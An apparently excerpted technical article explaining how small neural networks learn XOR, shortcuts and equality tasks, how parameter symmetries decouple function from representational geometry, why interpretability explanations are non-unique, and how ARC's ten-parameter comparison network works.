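Here η is the learning rate, a is the neuron's readout weight, t is the correct answer (0 or 1) and p is the network's output probability. The factor f′(z) is the slope of the nonlinearity at the neuron's pre-activation. *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) uses this formula to draw the paths that weight vectors follow during training.

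The slope of the ReLU is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, so an input with negative z does not change the neuron's weights. An input with positive z moves the weight vector either in the direction of that input or in the opposite direction. If the readout weight is positive, the vector moves in the input's direction when the answer is "true" and in the opposite direction when the answer is "false".

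If we train a neuron with a positive readout weight, no bias and weights (0.3, −0.1) on the four corners of exclusive-or, it starts out active at (1, −1), where z = 0.4, and at (1, 1), where z = 0.2. The first corner is true and pushes the weights along (1, −1), while the second is false and pushes them along (−1, −1). The two pushes add up to (0, −2). If we scale each push by 0.05, the weights move to (0.3, −0.2) and then to (0.3, −0.3), which points along the diagonal through the true corners. The pre-activation at (1, 1) is now zero, so that corner no longer affects the weights. The remaining push, from (1, −1), lengthens the weight vector without turning it.

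The weight vector is the sum of a part along each diagonal. At the start it is 0.2·(1, −1) + 0.1·(1, 1), and two steps later it is 0.3·(1, −1), so the useful part has grown and the other has vanished. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) calls the useful part the signal part and the other the opposing part. For a neuron with a negative readout weight, the signal part is instead the one along (1, 1) and the opposing part is the one along (1, −1), because that neuron should be active at the false corners.

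### Exclusive-or among irrelevant inputs

Glasgow studies a harder version in which the network has d inputs, each −1 or 1, and the answer is the exclusive-or of the first two. The other d − 2 inputs are random and irrelevant. The weight vector now has a third part, the weights on the irrelevant inputs, which is by far the largest at first. With random starting weights, the signal part is typically about 1/√d of the vector's length, or a tenth when d is 100.

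The irrelevant inputs therefore mostly decide whether the neuron is active. Flipping the signs of an example's first two inputs doesn't change the answer, because exclusive-or is the same at opposite corners. Usually the flip also leaves the neuron in the same state, active or inactive. If the neuron is inactive for both examples, neither pushes on its weights. If it is active for both, their pushes on the first two weights are equal and opposite, so they cancel. A push remains only when the flip switches the neuron on or off, which requires the first two inputs to contribute more to the pre-activation than all the irrelevant ones together.

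This is rare at first but becomes more common as the signal part grows, so the signal part grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to its size. In Glasgow's calculation, the exponential rate is 1/√(2π), about 0.4, per unit of training time (the number of steps times the learning rate), and the opposing part shrinks at the same rate. The irrelevant part barely changes. The signal part has to grow by a factor of about √d to match it in size, which takes time proportional to log d.

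The calculation assumes that the network's outputs are still close to zero. Later in training, a neuron with a large signal part gets a larger readout weight, which strengthens the next update to its signal part, so it outgrows the other neurons. It is therefore enough for a modest share of the neurons to develop a large signal part. Glasgow's proof relies on both layers growing at the same time and would not work if the readout weights were fixed.

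Turning the neurons greatly reduces the number of examples needed to learn the task. By the theorem, a wide enough network needs about d examples, multiplied by some power of log d, while methods that keep the hidden neurons' weights near their starting values need about d².

### A shortcut that training learns first

Real data often contain a simpler pattern that usually, but not always, gives the right answer. For example, an image classifier might recognise cows by the grass behind them. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) adds such a shortcut to Glasgow's task. The third input, x3, matches the answer in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples and contradicts it in the rest. With λ = 0.1, a network that copies x3 is right on 90% of the examples and wrong on the other 10%.

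The weight on x3, the shortcut, gets a strong push from the first step. A neuron with random weights is active on about half of the examples, and among these x3 matches the answer more often than not. The average push on the weight is a·(½ − λ), however small the weight is. The push on the signal part is about √d times smaller because it depends on the signal part's size. Both parts then grow exponentially, but the shortcut part is much larger when that growth begins.

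| Part of the weight vector | Early in training | Later, if the shortcut rarely fails |
|---|---|---|
| Signal (the useful diagonal) | grows from a tiny start | almost stops growing |
| Opposing (the other diagonal) | stays small | stays small |
| Shortcut (the weight on x3) | grows exponentially | keeps growing, but slowly |
| Remaining (irrelevant inputs) | barely changes | barely changes |

In a very short first phase, each neuron's shortcut weight takes the same sign as its readout weight. If it starts with the opposite sign, it shrinks to zero and then grows with the matching sign. In the second phase, the shortcut weights outgrow all the other weights, and the network's output comes to depend almost entirely on x3.

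The third phase takes most of the training. The network now classifies most examples correctly and with large logits, so their errors are close to zero and they contribute little to the gradient of any weight. Because the shortcut weight is large, flipping x1 and x2 also switches a neuron on or off less often, so more of the gradient contributions to the signal part cancel. A strong shortcut is therefore learned before exclusive-or and also slows the learning of it.

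LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows, the shortcut still dominates after about as many steps as learning exclusive-or alone would take. Accuracy then approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. With very small starting weights, the proof requires much larger batches, so the network trains on far more data than learning exclusive-or alone would take, and still doesn't learn exclusive-or.

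The restriction on λ is severe because it requires the shortcut's failures to become ever rarer, but only the third phase depends on this restriction. The proof that the network learns the shortcut first also covers a fixed λ below ½. The later behavior is less certain. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten neurons, the signal part stayed small when λ was 0.1. When the shortcut failed often enough, several neurons learned the signal after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. The shortcut remained, with some neurons having a large signal part and a small shortcut part, and the others the reverse.

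A simplified model of one neuron suggests why exclusive-or can catch up. Examples where the shortcut works and examples where it fails push the shortcut weight in opposite directions, and eventually these pushes balance. Both groups push the signal part the same way, so it keeps growing, at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is about 0.40 for λ = 0.1 and 0.09 for λ = 0.01, so in this model a more reliable shortcut delays exclusive-or, here by a factor of more than four, but never prevents it. The theorem is compatible with this because it covers only a limited training time.

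The results are relevant to two existing methods for making classifiers rely less on shortcuts. Just Train Twice uses the mistakes of a briefly trained network to find the minority examples. This can only work if the network has already learned the shortcut, so the first round of training must last at least as long as the early phases. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer, which assumes that the network has already learned the useful features. The separate groups of neurons in the simulations support that assumption, at least when the shortcut fails often enough.

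### Deciding whether two symbols are the same

In the second task, the network receives two symbols, s1 and s2, and must decide whether they are identical. Each symbol is a list of d numbers, so the network has 2d inputs. One arrangement of weights works for any symbols, whereas memorising the training symbols would not help with new ones.

Give a neuron the weights v for the first symbol and −v for the second. Its pre-activation is

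z = v·s1 − v·s2 = v·(s1 − s2)

This is zero whenever the symbols are equal, whether or not they appeared in training. With a second neuron that has the opposite weights, (−v, v), the two activations sum to |v·(s1 − s2)|. In the pre-activation plane, all equal pairs sit at the origin, and different pairs spread out along the diagonal on both sides of the origin.

For example, let v = (1, 1). The pair (2, 1) and (2, 1) gives z = 3 − 3 = 0, and the pair (2, 1) and (0, 1) gives z = 3 − 1 = 2. The pair (2, 1) and (1, 2) also gives 0, even though the inputs differ, because their difference is perpendicular to v. A network needs several different vectors v to detect such differences reliably.

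Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, build a complete solution from four neurons. Their networks have no biases, so something has to make the output positive for equal pairs. They use two neurons with weights (v, v) and (−v, −v), which add up to |v·(s1 + s2)|. The output is

y = |v·(s1 + s2)| − ρ·|v·(s1 − s2)|

and a positive value means "same". For equal pairs the second term vanishes and the answer is always right. For different pairs the two absolute values have the same distribution, so the negative term needs a larger readout weight, ρ. With random symbols, the network is right on a different pair with probability (2/π)·arctan ρ, which is 50% for ρ = 1 and 94% for ρ = 10. If each symbol is a single number, −1 or 1, then "different" is exclusive-or, and the weights (v, −v) lie on the familiar diagonal.

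Training can find these weights because of the rule about active inputs. Tong and Pehlevan simplify each update to adding or subtracting the input. Suppose the two training symbols, A and B, are perpendicular and have length 1. Consider a neuron with a negative readout weight, so that updates add different pairs to its weights and subtract equal pairs. Suppose its weights are A for the first symbol and B for the second.

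| Training pair | Pre-activation | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (A, B), different | 2 | (2A, 2B) |
| (A, A), same | 2 | (A, 2B − A) |
| (B, B), same | 2 | (A − B, B − A) |

After three updates, the weights have the form (v, −v) with v = A − B. Equal pairs now give a pre-activation of zero and no longer change the weights, while the pair (A, B) continues to lengthen them. With more symbols the process is noisier, but equal pairs always move the two halves toward summing to zero. Neurons with positive readout weights develop two equal halves instead. The general argument is a heuristic that treats neurons as independent, though simulations agree with it. Tong and Pehlevan also prove that, in the limit of infinite training data, the best weights have these forms in a related network that squares its pre-activations.

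### Rich and lazy training

Some training runs turn the neurons less than this. In rich training, the hidden neurons change a lot as they adapt to the task. In lazy training, they stay close to their random starting weights, and the network fits the data through many tiny adjustments. Tong and Pehlevan shift training between the two by changing one number, which scales down the network's output. The more it shrinks the output, the further the weights must move to fit the data.

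Networks trained on a limited set of symbols were tested on new ones. For rich networks, an approximate formula predicts accuracy from the number of training symbols alone. It gives about 91% for three symbols and 97% for five, however long the symbols are, and simulations matched it closely. With two symbols, accuracy was only 75%. The weights already had the right form, but the negative readout weights were no larger than the positive ones. This corresponds to ρ = 1, where the network classifies all equal pairs correctly but only half of the different ones.

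Lazy networks often needed hundreds or thousands of symbols, and longer symbols made the task harder. Tong and Pehlevan prove that the required number grows at worst as d². Lazy networks can do more than memorise, though, because equal and different pairs have different statistics, and random neurons can pick up some of the difference. For instance, the sum of all 2d inputs has twice the variance for equal pairs. When the symbols were very noisy, lazy networks usually did better than an ideal classifier that assumes only the training symbols ever occur. Rich networks came close to the best possible accuracy on new symbols.

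Tong and Pehlevan then used images instead of symbols. In one task, the network compared two blocks of random black and white squares, and in another it compared two shapes that might be rotated. Richer networks needed fewer training patterns in both tasks and performed better on larger images. In a third task, the network judged whether two photographs showed the same kind of object, using kinds absent from training. The richest network did worst on this task and a somewhat less rich one did best, so more change in the hidden layer isn't always better. Tong and Pehlevan suspect that the richest network overfitted the limited training data.

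*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* gives another example, with inputs that vary continuously. The network computes the exclusive-or of two angles, each of which counts as "on" in one half of the circle and "off" in the other. It receives the sine and cosine of each angle, but only the signs of the sines matter because the boundaries are at 0 and 180 degrees. Training shrank the weights on the cosines almost to zero. It also stretched the hidden representation near the boundaries and compressed it elsewhere, so a small change in angle changed the activations a lot only near a boundary. When the researchers left a block of angle pairs out of the training data, rich networks still gave the right answers there, but lazy ones did not.

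### ReLU and tanh

The networks in the last example used tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. A tanh neuron follows the same update formula but responds to different inputs, because the slope of tanh is 1 at zero and falls toward zero on both sides.

Suppose two inputs belong to the same class and give a neuron pre-activations of 2 and −0.5. In a ReLU neuron, the slope is zero at the second input, so only the first affects the weight update, and the neuron becomes more responsive to it. In a tanh neuron, the slope is about 0.07 at the first input and 0.79 at the second, so the second affects the update about eleven times as strongly. Training therefore tends to reduce differences within a class in tanh neurons and increase them in ReLU neurons.

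Alleman and colleagues found the effect of this in the representational geometry, which is the arrangement of the activation vectors. They trained networks with one hidden layer on four clusters of points, two in each class. In the tanh networks, clusters with the same label moved together in the hidden layer, so its geometry came to mirror the output labels. The ReLU networks kept more of the arrangement of the inputs. The researchers also tested whether a linear classifier could use the hidden layer to separate the clusters into groupings that the network had not learned. This became easier during training in ReLU networks and harder in tanh networks.

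The difference between tanh and ReLU networks depends on the task. When the clusters formed an exclusive-or square, neither could match the geometry of the labels in a single layer. As the researchers moved the clusters away from the square to make the classes linearly separable, tanh networks soon switched to the geometry of the labels, while ReLU networks changed gradually. Noisier training data made tanh networks behave more like ReLU networks.

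The tanh function differs from the ReLU because it is nearly straight around zero and levels off on both sides. To find out which property matters more, Alleman and colleagues capped the ReLU at 1, so that it levelled off on both sides but kept its kink at zero. The resulting networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting the ReLU's kink away from zero had a modest effect. These results are good evidence that levelling off on both sides is the main cause of the difference between tanh and ReLU networks. The same difference appeared in deeper networks and in image classifiers, though its size varied.

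### Many neurons, few directions

A wide ReLU network has far more neurons than it needs for these tasks, and training can make many of them redundant. If two neurons are active on exactly the same training inputs, the loss gradients for their weight vectors differ only by a factor, because each is scaled by its neuron's readout weight. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, gradually removes what remains of their initial weights. When the gradients and the decay balance, both weight vectors must lie along the same line.

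*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, July 2026) proves that, in networks that predict a number, the weights and biases collapse onto at most 2P − 1 directions. Here P is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups, including the case where all fall on one side. Three points at the corners of a triangle allow four such divisions, so even an enormous network would end up with at most seven directions. Neurons in each direction are active on a different set of training inputs. In an illustration with 1,000 neurons and two inputs, the neurons gathered along a few directions.

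The theorem applies to infinitely wide networks trained with random noise that shrinks to zero, and it assumes that the trained weights converge. Earlier proofs of this kind of collapse mostly needed special data, such as inputs perpendicular to each other or a training set of just three points. Liang and colleagues allow any set of distinct inputs, but their bound on the number of directions grows quickly with the amount of data. For ten points in general position in the plane, it allows up to 91 directions.

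## Networks that compute the same function with different geometry

The pictures in the previous sections show how particular networks separate their inputs. If another network can compute the same function but produce a very different picture, then we can learn less about the function from a picture than it seems. We can check this by hand for XOR networks because they are small.

### Stretching the picture

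The absolute-value solution to XOR (type 2) has h1 = ReLU(u), h2 = ReLU(−u) and y = h1 + h2 − 1/√2. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its readout weight by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input, because ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z). However, it stretches the plane of activations tenfold along the h1 axis, moving the corner (−1, 1) from (√2, 0) to (10√2, 0). The corner (1, −1) stays at (0, √2), and the false corners stay at the origin.

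A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input. Examples include swapping two neurons, splitting a neuron into two copies whose readout weights sum to the original's, and adding two identical neurons whose readout weights cancel. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss and colleagues catalogue such symmetries for networks with one hidden layer. They prove that, apart from reordering the neurons, any combination of these symmetries can change the activations in only three ways: by scaling a neuron's activations, duplicating them, or adding the activations of new neurons. Each change can also be made in reverse.

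Scaling a pre-activation by a positive number never changes its sign, so each input stays in the same quadrant of the pre-activation plane, but distances and angles can change.

### Two functions and three geometries

Researchers often summarise a geometry with a representational similarity matrix (RSM), in which each entry is the inner product of two inputs' activation vectors. If H is the matrix whose columns are the activation vectors, the RSM is HᵀH. To compare two networks, researchers commonly correlate the entries of their RSMs across all pairs of different inputs. Neuroscientists use the same method to compare networks with brains.

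In the type 1 solution, the XOR corner (−1, 1) has activations (√2, 2√2) and both false corners have (0, √2), so the inner product of its activations with those of either false corner is 4. The table gives this inner product for all six pairs of corners in type 1, type 4 (the textbook solution), and a modified version of type 1.

| Pair of corners | Type 1 | Type 4 | Type 1 with a third neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
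| (−1, 1) and (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, −1) and (1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 36 |
| (1, −1) and (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The geometries of types 1 and 4 are almost unrelated (correlation −0.03). That alone is unsurprising, because the two networks compute different functions away from the corners.

The third neuron in the last column is a copy of type 4's carrying neuron, ReLU(v + √2), with its incoming weights and bias multiplied by 3. Its readout weight is zero, so the modified network computes exactly the same function as type 1. But the modified network's geometry is nearly unrelated to type 1's (RSM correlation 0.08) and nearly the same as that of type 4 (0.99), which computes a different function. This combination is called a double dissociation between function and representation.

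A neuron with a readout weight of zero is easy to find and ignore. We could replace it with two identical neurons whose readout weights are 1 and −1. Their contributions would cancel, but each neuron would seem to matter because deleting either one alone would change the output.

Even without added neurons, some XOR solutions compute the same function with different geometry. Types 1 and 3 give the same logit everywhere in the square, but the correlation between their RSMs is −0.66. In type 2, all six inner products are zero, so the correlation between its RSM and any other network's is undefined.

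Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, had already proved a double dissociation for two-layer networks without a nonlinearity. They also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, which was unrelated to the digits. The network still gave every training image the same label as before, though this is a weaker condition than keeping the function identical.

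### Essential and auxiliary parts

The RSM is the sum of one table of products per neuron. Theiss and colleagues use this to separate the part of the geometry required to compute the function from the rest.

Whether an activation boundary is essential depends on a sum over all the neurons that share it, whichever way they face. Each neuron contributes its readout weight times the length of its vector of incoming weights and bias. If the sum is not zero, the boundary is essential, and the graph of the output has a crease there. If the sum is zero, the kinks cancel, as they do in ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). The neurons on essential boundaries make up the essential part of the RSM, and all other neurons make up the auxiliary part. In the modified type 1 network, the essential part is the type 1 column of the table, and the auxiliary part is nine times the type 4 column.

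Every essential boundary must belong to at least one neuron in any network that these symmetries can produce. In the type 2 solution, the line x1 = x2 is the only essential boundary. We can rescale its neurons, split them, or add others that make them harder to spot, but some neuron must still switch on or off along that line. The result is stronger for tanh networks, where every neuron of the smallest equivalent network persists, apart from a possible change of sign.

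This limits how much the picture can vary, but for ReLU networks the limit concerns the creases, which are already visible in the output. A researcher could find them by varying the inputs, without looking at the hidden neurons. Theiss and colleagues don't claim that their symmetries produce every network that computes a given function, and deeper networks can vary in further ways.

### How much freedom extra neurons give

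Wider networks can have more auxiliary neurons. Theiss and colleagues fix a reference RSM, such as one from a brain recording, and ask how widely the correlation between a network's RSM and this reference can range while the network computes the same function. The range grows with the number of neurons, up to a limit that is the same for every function.

With suitable inputs, the limit is the whole range. Write the P inputs as the columns of a matrix and add a row of ones. If this matrix has rank P, the correlation can come as close as we like to 1 or to −1, whatever the function and the reference. The number of hidden neurons that suffices is

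N* + P(P − 1)/2 − 1

where N* is the smallest number that can compute the function. For 100 inputs, this means 4,949 extra neurons. The rank condition requires at least P − 1 input dimensions, so a small set of images will usually meet it.

The four XOR corners do not meet this condition, because the matrix has only three rows and so its rank is at most 3. Geometrically, the rank falls short of 4 because the two diagonals share a midpoint.

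When the rank condition fails, some geometries may be impossible to produce. Theiss and colleagues give the example of a network whose single input is −1, 0 or 1. Suppose that in the reference RSM, −1 and 1 are similar to each other but not to 0. A ReLU neuron that is active at both −1 and 1 must also be active at 0, where its activation is the average of the other two. So no ReLU network with one hidden layer has an RSM that correlates positively with the reference.

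A similar argument works for the XOR square. Suppose a neuron has positive activations p and q at the two false corners. Its pre-activations at the true corners add up to p + q, so its activations there total at least p + q. If we multiply the activations at the two ends of each side, the four products add up to at least (p + q)², which is at least 4pq. The product for the diagonal, pq, is therefore no larger than the average for the sides. The same holds for the other diagonal, and for sums over any number of neurons.

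The geometry of the labels can serve as a reference, in which corners with the same label are similar and corners with different labels are not. Same-label corners lie on the diagonals, so the correlation with this reference can never be positive, however wide the network is. This agrees with the single-layer results of Alleman and colleagues. The limit comes from the arrangement of the inputs, and it applies even if the network computes something other than XOR.

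### Choosing the smallest weights

So far we have treated all networks that compute the function equally, but training may be more likely to produce some than others. Weight decay, for instance, pushes training towards networks with a small norm, which here is the sum of squares of the incoming weights, biases and readout weights.

Rescaling a neuron changes this sum. In type 2, each neuron has an incoming vector of length 1 and a readout weight of 1, so it adds 1² + 1² = 2 to the sum. After the tenfold stretch, it adds 10² + 0.1² = 100.01. The product of the two lengths has to stay at 1, and the sum is smallest when they are equal. Minimizing the sum also removes auxiliary neurons, because they add to it without helping to compute the function.

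Type 1, as written in the earlier table of solutions, is not at its minimum cost. Its first neuron has an incoming vector of length 1 and a readout weight of 2. Its second neuron, which has a bias of √2, has an incoming vector of length √3 and a readout weight of −1. Rescaling each neuron so that its incoming vector's length equals the absolute value of its readout weight reduces the total cost from 9 to 2·(2 + √3), or about 7.46, without changing the function.

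Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all minimum-norm networks for a function have the same RSM, whatever their width. Under these conditions, each essential boundary contributes to the RSM in proportion to its contribution to the function. All six XOR solutions meet the conditions, so each has a single minimum-norm geometry across all widths of two or more neurons.

The conditions do not always hold. Consider a tent-shaped function of one input that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. It equals

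ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

but it also equals the mirror image of this formula, with x replaced by −x. For inputs above 1, all three neurons are active in the first version and none in the second. Both versions have the same minimum norm, so the norm cannot choose between them. With six or more neurons, the network can also mix the two versions in any proportion, which gives a continuous range of geometries.

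Minimum norm determines a unique geometry for each function defined on the whole input plane, but not for the XOR task, because the diagonal and anti-diagonal solutions are different functions. Choosing between them requires more data or another rule.

Networks might have small norms because this makes them less sensitive to errors in their weights. In the stretched type 2 network, an error of 0.01 in the first neuron's readout weight changes the logit at (−1, 1) by about 0.14, compared with 0.014 before the stretch. Braun and colleagues prove for linear networks that random weight errors do the least damage when a closely related norm, which counts the size of the activations instead of the incoming weights, is at its minimum. Minimizing that norm also gives a unique RSM. Neither resistance to noisy inputs nor good performance on new data narrows down the geometry in the same way.

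In their experiments, ReLU networks with rescaled, duplicated or irrelevant neurons also lost accuracy faster when they added noise to the weights. These results make small norms a reasonable assumption for some networks, but neither group proves that ordinary training reaches the minimum.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

We can know every activation in a network and still disagree about what it is doing. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, took a small XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and looked for every explanation of it that meets the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability.

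They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections that still compute XOR after the rest are removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they then tried to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron. An assignment was valid if each neuron's activations could be divided into two groups that matched its gate's outputs. The circuits had 45,543 valid assignments in total, an average of 535.8 each.

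They also worked in the other direction, starting with a logical formula and searching for neurons that carry out its steps. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with activations from another input and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They tried only two formulas. Both fitted perfectly, with a combined total of 159 possible locations in the network.

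In these totals, Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in where they place the same algorithm. Some such differences are expected, because either of two duplicate neurons can serve as the location of a step. The network therefore does not have 45,543 different algorithms. But some of the explanations also differ in their logic, and those differences are harder to dismiss.

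*Paper Spotlight*, a 2025 blog post about this work, gives a simple example. Its network has three hidden neurons with a very steep sigmoid, so that their activations are almost exactly 0 or 1. For inputs of 0 and 1, the neurons compute h1 = x1, h2 = x2 and h3 = AND(x1, x2), and the output is 1 when h1 + h2 − 2·h3 is greater than ½. There are two ways to read this:

| | First quantity | Second quantity | Output |
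|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | h1 − h3: x1 but not x2 | h2 − h3: x2 but not x1 | OR of the two |
| Second reading | 1 − h3: not both | h1 + h2 − h3: at least one | AND of the two |

Both readings are correct for all four inputs. They use the same weights and activations and differ only in how they group the terms of the sum. Fixing the geometry, as minimum norm does, would therefore not settle which reading is right.

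Both readings fail to describe the network if we force h3 to be 1 when both inputs are 0, a state outside the four normal cases. Both quantities in the first reading and the second quantity in the second reading then become −1, which can't be a logical value. A stricter standard that required an explanation to cover every state of the neurons would reject both readings. Méloux and colleagues suggest moving toward such a standard. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would help, since simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

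The number of circuit interpretations also rose quickly with network size. Widening both hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

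### Does it matter?

One response is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view themselves and compare the situation to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. *Paper Spotlight* takes a similar position, arguing that an explanation can show that a network has learned the wrong lesson even if other explanations exist.

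This is reasonable if the purpose is to predict or control a network. It is less reassuring if someone has to rely on one explanation as evidence, for example in a safety review. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers that case and concludes that evidence from circuits does not hold up under defensible changes in the method of analysis.

Another response is that different circuits may be versions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word or word fragment from earlier in the text, and they varied how common these items were in the training data. The circuits for common and rare items looked different, but the connections in each also worked for the other kind of item. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by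 most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two separate rules, and it found different mechanisms. This is good evidence that different circuits need not mean different computations, although the study did not look at individual features inside each component.

Redundancy also appears at the level of single neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small language models questions that require an intermediate step. One question asks about the main character of *The Lion King*, Simba, but its correct answer is Scar. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character?" usually made the model prefer Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question.

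The full group changed the model's preference in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This was more common when the model had been less confident in the correct answer (13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13), but Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data.

In a separate experiment on capital cities, two ways of testing the same 12 neurons gave very different results. Setting the neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other questions changed almost nothing, because their activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on these neurons even though they carried no detectable information about the particular city.

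## Comparing two numbers with a ten-parameter network

If a network has thousands of valid explanations, we need a way to tell whether any of them is good enough. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, proposes that a good explanation should let someone calculate the network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on a sample of inputs. In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks that are hard to explain by this standard. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

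In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC writes M(d, n) for a network with d hidden neurons that takes n numbers as input, so the network for this task is M(2, 2). It has ten parameters and gives the wrong position for about 1 pair in 13,000 when both numbers come from a standard normal distribution.

M(2, 2) is a recurrent network, which means that it reads its inputs one at a time and uses the same weights at every step. Its two activations, together called the hidden state, carry information from one step to the next. The state h starts at (0, 0). For each new number x, the network computes

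z = W_hh·h + W_hi·x

and replaces h with ReLU(z). After the last number, the logits are W_oh·h, one for each position, and the larger logit is the network's answer. The matrix W_hi holds two weights, and W_hh and W_oh hold four each. There are no biases.

### An exact version with weights of 1 and −1

ARC's analysis of the trained network led to a version that never makes a mistake. All its weights are 1 or −1, and each step computes

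z1 = −h1 + h2 + x and z2 = h1 − h2 − x

The logit for the first position is h1 − h2, and the logit for the second is h2 − h1. ARC numbers the inputs from zero, so x0 is the first number and x1 the second. Two pairs show the steps:

| Pair (x0, x1) | First pre-activations | Hidden state | Second pre-activations | Hidden state | Logits | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 1.2) | (0.3, −0.3) | (0.3, 0) | (0.9, −0.9) | (0.9, 0) | (0.9, −0.9) | first |
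| (−0.5, −1.3) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (−0.8, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.8) | second |

After the first step, the hidden state is (ReLU(x0), ReLU(−x0)), and the difference between these two activations is always x0. The second step therefore always forms

z1 = x1 − x0 and z2 = x0 − x1

whatever the signs of the two numbers. The two pre-activations are opposite, as in the absolute-value pair, so the ReLU again bends a diagonal line into an L, with equal pairs at the corner. This time the readout is h1 − h2, which cancels the kinks, so the logits are x1 − x0 and x0 − x1.

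The ReLU serves a different purpose here than in exclusive-or. The line x0 = x1 separates the two classes in the input plane, so a single neuron that received both numbers at once could solve the task. But M(2, 2) has to pass the first number through a ReLU before it receives the second. A single neuron would turn both −0.5 and −1.3 into 0. With two neurons of opposite sign, the active one keeps the number's size, and which one is active records its sign.

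### Six pieces of the input plane

The trained network works the same way as the exact version, but its weights are less regular. ARC rescales the network's neurons so that the input weights are exactly 1 and −1, which leaves the output unchanged. After rescaling, the weight from each neuron to itself lies between −1 and 0, and the weight from each neuron to the other is at least 1. The readout weights have the same signs as in the exact version.

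To see what such a network does, take a made-up example with weights in these ranges:

z1 = −½·h1 + 1½·h2 + x and z2 = 1½·h1 − ½·h2 − x

Suppose the readout makes the second logit minus the first equal to Δ = h2 − h1. The network answers "second" when Δ is positive and "first" when it is negative.

Because there are no biases, every activation boundary passes through the origin or ends there. The first step puts a crease along the vertical axis, where x0 changes sign. At the second step, each neuron switches on or off along one ray on either side of that axis. Six rays therefore cut the plane into six pieces, each a linear region where the same neurons stay active:

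| Piece | Active at the second step | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| x0 > 0, x1 above 1½·x0 | first neuron | ½·x0 − x1 |
| x0 > 0, x1 between ½·x0 and 1½·x0 | both | 2·x0 − 2·x1 |
| x0 > 0, x1 below ½·x0 | second neuron | 1½·x0 − x1 |
| x0 < 0, x1 above ½·x0 | first neuron | 1½·x0 − x1 |
| x0 < 0, x1 between 1½·x0 and ½·x0 | both | 2·x0 − 2·x1 |
| x0 < 0, x1 below 1½·x0 | second neuron | ½·x0 − x1 |

ARC shows that the trained network's logit difference has the same form on every piece, Δ = a0·x0 − a1·x1, with both coefficients positive. Within a piece, Δ can be zero only on the line x1 = (a0/a1)·x0. In the first row of the table, this line is x1 = ½·x0, but the piece lies entirely above x1 = 1½·x0. The line does not cross the piece, so Δ never changes sign there and the answer is always right. The other three pieces with one active neuron work the same way.

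The decision boundary therefore runs only through the two pieces where both neurons are active, which also contain the line x0 = x1. The made-up network has equal coefficients on these pieces, so its boundary is exactly that line and it makes no errors. But the coefficients are equal only if the weights add up correctly. If we change the weight from the first neuron to the second from 1.5 to 1.501, a0 becomes 2.001 on the middle piece with positive x0, while a1 stays at 2. The boundary there moves to x1 = 1.0005·x0. The network now gets (1, 1.0003) wrong, because Δ is 2.001 − 2.0006 = 0.0004, which is positive even though x1 is larger.

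In the trained network, the two coefficients agree to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048, on both middle pieces. A line with slope 1 + 1/2,048 makes an angle of about ½ · 1/2,048 radians with the line x0 = x1. The network is wrong only between these two lines, in one thin sliver on each side of the origin. The two slivers together cover an angle of 1/2,048 radians out of a full circle of 2π. Pairs of independent standard normal numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is about

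1 / (2π · 2¹¹) ≈ 1 in 13,000

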